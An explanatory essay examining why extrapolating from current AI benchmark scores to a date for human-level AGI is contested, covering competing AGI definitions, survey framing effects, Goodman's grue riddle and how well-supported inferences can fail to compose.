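# Extrapolating from Today's AI to Human-Level AI: Why the Inference Is Contested

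## The inference from current AI systems to human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match humans across most or all cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on the exact threshold. Many predictions of when it will arrive start from what existing AI systems can do and how fast they have been improving. In late 2026, the abilities of these systems look uneven. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found by working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with proof-checking software the next day. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had given leading models ordinary tasks from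 its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best of them met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its human staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models, tested in November, also fell short of the staff standard.

Observers who accept the proof disagree about how much it implies about AI's abilities in other areas. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether it marked the beginning of superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long spoken about the dangers of AI, called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considered the possibility that the ability behind the proof extends little beyond abstract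 fields like mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Benchmarks, generality and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, consists of software engineering problems from public code repositories, and a system's score is the share it solves. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the top, so it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98%. Researchers then write harder tests, which makes it difficult to compare systems over long periods, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined score can hide differences between subjects. According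 to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks when it took first place on the index, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software ones.

A narrow system does one kind of task, however well. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A general system can handle many kinds of task, including ones its makers didn't plan for. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers who felt around the turn of the century that their field had settled for narrow projects. Today's models don't fit neatly into either category. A single model can write code, translate and prove theorems, so it isn't narrow, but there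 is no agreed number or range of tasks that makes a system general. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme for grading AI systems distinguishes narrow from general systems but doesn't specify that number.

Developers train current models in two main stages. In pre-training, a large language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the result as a representation of statistical regularities in language. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This second stage works best on checkable tasks, where a program can mark the answer quickly and with little computation, for example by running tests on code or putting a formal proof through a proof checker. Judgement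 tasks, such as choosing a research direction, can't be marked this way, so developers have to rely on slow human opinion or another model's estimate. Checkable tasks are also easier to turn into benchmarks, so benchmark scores come disproportionately from the kind of work at which training is most effective.

### The premises and the three extrapolations

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay whose own thesis is that AGI is impossible, complains that people frequently read the steady rise of benchmark scores as a sign that general intelligence is approaching. That is a critic's summary, and a compressed one. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

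1. The scores of AI systems on tested tasks are rising on a trend.
2. The trend will continue.
3. The scores reflect an ability that extends to untested tasks.
4. That ability will show in real work.
5. So human-level general AI will arrive around a given date.

Premise 1 reports observations, and the next three premises extrapolate from them. Premise 2 extrapolates across time, premise 3 across tasks, and premise 4 from test performance to performance at work. Predicting when AI will reach human level also requires choosing which score counts as human level, and that choice depends on the definition of AGI.

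A person can accept any one of these extrapolations and reject another. Someone may expect scores in mathematics and coding to keep climbing for years but think they will be a poor guide to performance at other work, a possibility Williams raised after the Riemann proof. *What General Intelligence Requires* raises the same doubt on theoretical grounds, arguing that gains on benchmarks are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not test for all of them. Another person may regard today's models as truly general, if still weak, and expect progress to stall for lack of computing power or money. A third may accept that progress will continue and that the models are general, but still doubt that a system that answers well-posed questions can hold down a job. All three could give the same late date for AGI, but no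 single piece of evidence would change all their minds.

Premises 3 and 4 are appealing partly because of our experience with people. A person who passes the bar exam has usually learned much that the exam doesn't cover, so employers can treat the result as a sign of wider competence. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that the same score is weaker evidence of a machine's abilities, because standardized tests written for humans don't distinguish a system that reproduces its training data from one that learns flexibly. A machine may therefore be unable to do what a person with the same score can do.

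Nor is it enough to support the premises one at a time. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, studies the chains of reasoning that lead from a test score to a practical decision. In a typical chain, a model scores highly on a broad set of tests; evaluators read the score as evidence of general reasoning; they expect a product built on the model to perform a professional task; they expect human review to improve the output; and on that basis a firm authorizes its use. Four different things are in play here: the answers to the test, the output of the product, the work after review, and the consequences of relying on it. The score records only the first. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two neighbouring inferences and Warr means "has enough support for the intended use", then

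$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

Good support for each inference separately is not enough to support chaining them together. Usually this is because the first inference's conclusion differs from the second's starting point, even though the same word describes both. A benchmark and a law firm both involve "legal tasks", but the benchmark may supply the relevant text with each question, while the firm needs someone to find the current law and cite it. Reynolds gives a case where such a gap had consequences. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

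The argument is weakest in its use of the word "ability" in premises 3 and 4. One study might show that success on one set of test questions predicts success on new questions of many kinds. Another might show that an AI product does useful work in one office. Even if both studies were sound, the argument would still lack a reason to think that what the first study measured produced the result in the second.

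### A worked example: a model that excels at coding tests

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Inferring from this result that human-level general AI is a few years off requires several further assumptions.

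The inference requires scores to keep rising. SWE-Bench Pro scores can't rise for long because the scale ends at 100%, so the trend has to continue on harder benchmarks or on a merged index, and the observer has to trust that a point gained there means about as much as a point gained before. The causes of the rise, including investment and the growth of computing power, also have to persist. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, largely assume that they will, and list what could prove the assumption wrong: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. The trend has held so far, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvement in coding. People who distrusted the trend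 have also been wrong. Williams notes that, not long before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050.

The skill also has to extend beyond the problems in the test, and the evidence for that is mixed even within programming. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on the first benchmark but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, a benchmark of demanding coding tasks marked to production standards, so it would be badly wrong to read the first score as the share of all programming it can do. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 13.4% on FrontierCode, did hold on both benchmarks. But predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing the level of ability, not just that models are improving. Extrapolating beyond programming requires a stronger assumption, that whatever makes the model good at repairing software also makes it good at negotiating a contract or teaching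 a class, and no coding score can establish that.

Finally, the skill has to carry over to a workplace. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) partly tests this, with tasks taken from companies' private production code, whose solutions are not on the public internet. The successor model Fable 5.1 ranked first and resolved 38.8% of the tasks. The benchmark has only ten tasks and comes from a single company, so the figure is rough. Somebody has also chosen each problem and decided in advance what counts as solving it. A working engineer has to find out what the customer wants, decide which complaints matter, and deal with anything the repair later breaks. Either the model would have to do these things too, or the employer would have to reorganize the job so that it didn't need to.

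Hong and colleagues give three general reasons why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to usefulness. Benchmark designers often calibrate their tests to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically for the tests. Models can still progress from doing well on tests to doing useful work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and the group now partly automates its chart-making. At Epoch, at least, this progress is happening one task at a time, unlike the single moment of arrival that premise 5 suggests.

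### Capability, deployment and effect on society

People who agree on every premise may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that AGI forecasters often conflate. *Capability existence* begins when a system with a given ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* comes when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states become measurable on a significant scale. Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

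The stages may be far apart in time. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity did not rise across the sector until two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so they advise against assuming that the old delays will recur. Experts do treat the stages as distinct. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, was 2116. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since changing the framing alone moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

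Taken strictly, the conclusion of the five-premise inference is about capability existence. Premise 4 mentions real work, but it concerns field performance, meaning how well a system does a job when someone gives it one. Adoption, meaning how many people give it jobs and with what economic effect, is a separate matter. It depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on what the system can do, so the fact that an office does not use AI does not show that AI cannot do its work.

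The choice of stage also affects what governments should monitor. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures be based on capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it. Policy on labour and education can be based on economic effects, which give governments more time to observe and adjust.

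## What the term AGI leads people to expect

The five-premise inference ends in a predicted date for human-level general AI, which most people who offer such dates call AGI. Some researchers think the term itself makes the inference look stronger than it is. To judge that claim, it helps to know why people introduced the term and how many meanings it now has.

### From a research label to a product claim

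*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which presents Google DeepMind's scheme for grading AI systems, traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists. They defined it more simply as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

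The label AGI identified researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines when most of their colleagues were building narrow systems such as spam filters. After years of disappointed hopes, the larger ambition had become slightly disreputable. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel recalling that when he talked about thinking machines in those years, "people thought you were a nutcase". The label didn't need a precise threshold to identify these researchers, because no existing system came near any threshold they might have chosen.

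The meaning of AGI has since narrowed in some uses and expanded in others. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that the term at first covered any task a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones among them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine is conscious.

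*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI. Microsoft's share in OpenAI's later work depended on that declaration, so both companies also had a financial interest in when AGI could be declared. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

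### Four definitions applied to one system

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues like using economic value as a measure, but see two difficulties. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market price. A system also produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a law could prevent a fully capable system from meeting the definition.

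Morris and colleagues replace the single finishing line with a grid. One side of it records generality, either narrow or general. The other records performance, in levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

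Systems are compared only with people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. On this grid, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman and narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT was "Emerging AGI". A "Competent AGI" would reach the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most older definitions best, whereas OpenAI's charter describes something closer to the exceptional level.

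Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology instead. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. From it they take ten broad abilities, among them mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. If $a_i$ is the share of the tasks for ability $i$ that a system can do, and $w_i$ is the weight of that ability, the AGI score is

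$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = 0.1 .$$

A score of 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Legg now distinguishes several stages of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an AI agent reaches minimal AGI when it can do the mental tasks that most people can do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, up to inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. Minimal AGI is a much lower bar than the charter's, since an ordinary person doesn't outperform the workforce at most jobs.

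GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for these definitions because prominent people have said that it qualifies. The strongest evidence of its generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. OpenAI's proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't count as evidence for Astra in the same way. A different and more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

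| Definition | What counts as success | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult or better on most non-physical tasks | Undecided, though it passes as "Emerging AGI" |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks on ten cognitive abilities | No, unless it has acquired long-term memory storage |
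| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Undecided; a clear failure at one ordinary task would make it a no |
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Doing many things beyond what it was directly trained to do | Yes, as for the language models of 2023 |

The charter row is marked "not shown" because no one has compared Astra with people across most kinds of paid work, and in Epoch AI's office tests even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the staff standard. The verdict on "Competent AGI" is open because Morris and colleagues deliberately published no list of tasks and no pass mark. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but a system that scores zero in any one ability cannot score above 90% overall.

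People who judge intelligence by how efficiently a system learns can still disagree about Astra. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once a leading model has grasped how one of the benchmark's environments works, it generally proceeds about as efficiently as a person. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire internet first. Astra does well when efficiency is measured by the actions it takes in a new environment, but badly when it is measured by the amount of text it was trained on.

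Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, carried out a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and it couldn't be judged under the economic one without data on machines replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is an illustration, not a measurement. Still, it supports the remark that the leading definitions describe three different quantities rather than "three estimates of one quantity." More evidence about a system can improve an estimate of one of these quantities without settling which one to care about.

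### How the word encourages extrapolation

A listener can pick up three assumptions from the term AGI without noticing: that AI systems lie on one scale from narrow to general, that a threshold on this scale marks human level, and that a system past the threshold has the full set of human abilities. Together, these assumptions make it feel natural to infer a date for human-level AI from benchmark trends.

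Level of ability and generality are separate dimensions, as Agüera y Arcas argues. Putting AI systems and people on a single scale, with spam filters near one end and people near the other, hides this difference and makes any rise in a benchmark score look like movement toward the human end. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A person with a doctorate knows far more than a child but isn't obviously more general. Generality also has several meanings. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) counts eight in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and its performance on data absent from its training. Developers may be able to train a model for an immense range of tasks, yet it may still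 be poor at picking up an unfamiliar one in use.

In the scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher whatever the weights, but its distance from 100% depends heavily on them. Equal weights give 57%. Giving long-term memory storage half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other nine abilities gives 32%, while giving memory storage no weight gives 63%. A forecast depends even more on whether it uses the total or the separate abilities. A straight line through the two models' equally weighted totals reaches 100% around 2028 or 2029. Straight lines through the separate abilities never all reach 100%, because GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Two data points are a poor basis for either forecast, but the single total makes it seem possible to predict a date.

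The term AGI implies a threshold, which leads people to expect an event rather than a continuing trend. Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, observes that people who hear a date for AGI divide time into before and after, with different rules for each. Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to popularize the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The threshold would be less objectionable if AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, notes that a system would then have met all the usual definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because today's AI has uneven abilities, a system may meet one definition years before another.

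People expect AGI to have a whole package of abilities because abilities tend to come together in humans, which is also why passing a bar exam is a sign of wider competence. Nobody would check whether someone who has passed a doctoral exam in physics can play noughts and crosses. Yet some language models that did very well on advanced science exams kept losing at the game and failed to identify the reason. Ten years earlier, someone told only about the exam results would almost certainly have assumed that the models could play it well.

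Hendrycks and colleagues describe how engineering can hide such gaps. Users paste whole codebases into a model's working memory because it can't store what it learned yesterday, and developers attach a search engine because the model recalls facts unreliably. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. The workarounds produce useful results, but they argue that a long prompt doesn't replace memory in tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

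Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language gains a much wider capacity. Some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas in language models these abilities don't separate so cleanly. If this is right, abilities in machines do come together to some extent, though not necessarily in the same combination as in humans. A later section examines whether test scores support this statistically.

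None of this proves the three assumptions false. Togelius accepts that people can hold them, and asks only that they "argue them separately, not smuggle them in via terminology". The critics base their charge on how people talk. They haven't run an experiment in which one group reads about "AGI", another reads a list of specific abilities, and both then extrapolate from the same benchmark results. The word plausibly encourages extrapolation, but none of these critics has measured how much.

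### Vague, undefinable or misleading

Critics of the term AGI have at least three different complaints, though they are often grouped together as if they had one. An answer to one complaint may not address the others.

Toner argues that the term AGI has become too vague for the way people use it. It covers a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings, which did no harm while AI was far from all of them. Now the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One person may use the term to mean a current model with tools, another an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third a conscious copy of the human brain. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters for the argument at hand. For someone worried about runaway progress, that is fully automated AI research, and for someone worried about permanent job loss, it is AI as adaptable as a person. A third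 milestone is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

Togelius goes further and argues that no satisfactory definition is possible. AGI can't mean solving every possible problem, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Togelius then tries the most defensible alternative, a system that can do perhaps 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But which tasks are important depends on the technology of the day. Machines took over copying manuscripts from monks and setting type from typesetters, so on a literal reading of this definition, humanity has already reached AGI several times. Fixing the list of tasks at January 2025 would avoid this problem, but the definition would go out of date within a year. Including every task that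 will ever become important would make the definition impossible to test, since it would take decades to find out which tasks those are.

This dilemma is less damaging to forecasts than to the concept. A forecaster can ask when AI will do 90% of the non-physical tasks that people were paid for in January 2025, and the answer would be useful even if the question seemed dated by 2035. But the forecaster can't treat that answer as the date when human workers will have nothing left to do, because by then people may be paid for other things.

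A separate criticism of the term AGI is that it misleads, which a word can do even when each speaker has defined it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list six traps in choosing research goals that they say talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word hides that people want different things. Another, "generality debt", is putting off hard decisions about what a system is for on the grounds that it will be able to do everything. They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, because an experimenter who never says exactly what a result would show can fit almost any result to the goal.

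A predicted date for AGI can also mislead people about when AI will become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list as separate milestones an AI that can engineer a pandemic and one that can conduct sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, either of which may come before or after AGI. A government that waited for AGI before acting could therefore be too late to guard against either.

### What defenders of the word can say

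The term AGI was coined to distinguish general AI from narrow AI, and that distinction still applies. Plenty of useful AI remains narrow, and a company that makes only an image generator has a different project from one that wants a single model to do all kinds of mental work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI", and most readers will understand roughly what that means. Toner would accept the distinction but not the word. On Toner's account, ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022, and people who felt it didn't deserve the name AGI responded by inventing another term, "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

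A vague term can still be useful. Love and justice are vague, as Toner says, and nobody proposes to drop those words. People can also use the word AGI and still discuss particular abilities. This is a fair defence of using AGI in conversation to indicate the broad direction of AI development. It doesn't cover forecasts that name a year, because the listener needs to know what would make the forecast wrong.

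Defenders of the term AGI can point to definitions that come with tests. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a new version of the Turing test that keeps the tasks secret until the test begins, so developers can't train for them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a test score, although they advise looking at the whole profile, since a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

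Such tests answer Toner's complaint and much of Togelius's, but they don't guarantee that a system that passes deserves to be called AGI. The $100 billion profit threshold is easy to measure, apart from the question of which profits the AI itself generated, but Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better would succeed, but they doubt it, because "intelligence" and "generality" carry cultural associations that careful definitions won't remove. If an engineer announces AGI in the sense of a particular test, newspapers will probably report it as AGI in other senses too. The announcements of September 2026, which came without any definition, give that worry some support.

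### How wording moves forecasts

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues offers firmer evidence that wording affects forecasts. Respondents gave even odds that *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would arrive by 2047. They gave even odds that *full automation of labour*, when machines could do the same for every occupation, would arrive by 2116.

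A gap of 69 years is hard to square with a single coherent forecast. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Let $T$ be the year in which machines can first do every task and $L$ the year in which they can first do every occupation. Then

$$L \le T \;\Rightarrow\; P(L \le t) \ge P(T \le t) \quad \text{for every year } t,$$

and the even-odds date for occupations can't be later than the one for tasks. Averaging the views of many researchers doesn't remove the problem. If each of them respected the inequality, the average would respect it too.

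Sarma and colleagues read the second milestone as including deployment, and if the respondents did too, that would explain much of the gap. But Grace and colleagues had told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Perhaps the respondents thought about adoption anyway. Or perhaps "task" made them think of something small and well defined, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon's or a teacher's entire working life, including the parts that nobody writes down as tasks. If the second explanation is right, the gap is a small-scale version of the wider dispute, because people find it easier to imagine AI mastering each item on a list than mastering the job the list was meant to describe.

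Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. Even for a single milestone, framing shifted the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, for instance when the question asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. That is about as large as the shift that made headlines between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer over the same period, so the choice of milestone affected the size of the change but not its direction.

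Clearer definitions would remove some, but not all, of the disagreement about when AGI will come. Sarma and colleagues find that even when using the same definition, people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

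## From tasks that were tested to tasks that were not

Even a forecaster who defines AGI precisely has to rely on premise 3, the assumption that success on tested tasks extends to untested ones. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with such extensions using an invented colour. An object is *grue* if it is examined before a certain time $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ was green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first statement implies that the next emerald dug up after $t$ will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before $t$ doesn't help, because each of them will fit both descriptions.

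Reynolds applies the riddle to benchmarks. A model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is provided, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All these descriptions fit the score, but they imply different results when a client needs someone to find the current law.

The same rivalry exists for AI as a whole. Let $G$ be the general hypothesis, that a model has general reasoning ability. Let $R$ be a restricted one, that it succeeds where a program can check the answer and the format is familiar, and does poorly elsewhere. If every task in the tests is checkable and familiar, both hypotheses predict the same scores $D$, so $P(D \mid G) = P(D \mid R)$. Bayes' rule then gives

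$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} .$$

Someone who thought the restricted hypothesis was twice as likely as the general one before seeing the scores should still think so afterwards, no matter how high the scores are.

The choice has to rest on something else. Goodman's answer for emeralds was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". "Intelligent" is entrenched too, but its record comes from predictions about people. The restricted hypothesis is also much less contrived than grue. Nobody knows of a reason why an emerald's colour should depend on when someone looks at it, but a model's ability might depend on whether a program can check its answers, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks where one can. Pre-training is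 a reason to expect broader ability, because it exposes a model to nearly everything people write about. A sensible observer would probably give some weight to both hypotheses and to many intermediate ones.

*Projectibility* is the question of whether evidence supports extending a pattern from observed cases to a stated set of unobserved ones. Reynolds insists that it applies to a particular inference, not to a benchmark itself. The same score may be good evidence about further questions written to the same rules but poor evidence about open-ended professional work.

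### More subjects or different conditions

If a model does well in law, testing it in medicine, physics and history can show whether its ability is limited to law. But if each new question also contains everything needed to answer it and has an answer key, success is equally likely under the restricted hypothesis and the general one. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks. Adding more of these tasks broadens the range of subjects without varying the conditions in dispute.

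It is more informative to vary those conditions deliberately. Reynolds discusses an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Let $\delta_i$ be the resulting change in a model's score on question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are two ways to average the changes over $N$ questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i, \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_i| .$$

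Gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in $L$, the net change in score, but not in INS, the item instability. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median size of the net change was 0.0068, while the median instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Some of that instability may be ordinary variation between runs. The pairings also share questions and related models, so Reynolds counts them as one dataset rather than 32 independent confirmations. Still, real documents are full of irrelevant text, and a stable average is little help to someone who needs to know which tasks the model will get wrong.

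The most direct evidence comes from sampling the tasks that matter. Reynolds constructs an example, with invented results, of an Ontario law firm that wants to use an AI tool for two kinds of question in employment law: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The firm tries the tool on 200 past requests of each kind, has lawyers review every memo, and decides in advance to tolerate serious defects in up to 3% of the reviewed memos. It finds defects in 1 of the 200 memos on termination clauses, which puts the true rate below 2.35% with 95% confidence. It finds them in 18 of the 200 on notice periods, which puts that rate above 5.90% with the same confidence. The firm can therefore use the tool for termination clauses but not for notice periods. Pooling the two as "employment law" would have given a defect rate of 4.75%, which is much higher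 than the rate found for termination clauses and much lower than the rate found for notice periods.

With results like these, the firm wouldn't need to know whether the underlying model has general legal reasoning. Someone predicting AGI can't get equivalent results, because AGI would have to handle most or all cognitive tasks, which nobody can sample exhaustively, and the models in question don't exist yet. They have to combine studies of different tasks and different systems instead.

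### A chain that fails although its links hold

Reynolds's principle that two well-supported inferences don't necessarily make a well-supported chain is easiest to accept when the studies concern different things, but it also holds when they concern the same systems and documents. In another hypothetical legal example, several AI systems draft memos and lawyers review them. One study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and a second finds that the lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Together, these findings don't necessarily establish that the system with the highest score will produce the best final memos.

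Suppose, however, that the weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can spot, while the stronger ones mostly leave out an important case, which nothing in the draft reveals. The figures below assume 100 drafts from each of two systems and, apart from the 90%, are illustrative.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 40 | 5 |
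| Defective final memos | 0 | 5 |
| Defective final memos predicted from the 90% average | 4 | 1 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, so the 90% is correct. The stronger system also has the better drafts, so the first study is correct too. Yet its final memos are worse. If $B$ is the benchmark score, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo, the prediction requires

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B) .$$

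The second study supplies only $P(Z \mid D)$, the result of review averaged over all systems. It can safely replace $P(Z \mid D, B)$ if the benchmark score adds no information about review once the state of the draft is known. Here the score does add information, because better systems make different kinds of mistakes.

The example is invented, but as models improve, the errors that remain may be the ones people find hardest to notice. This possibility matters for any forecast that is based on the assumption that a higher score means the same competence with fewer errors.

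### What a passed test reveals about the method

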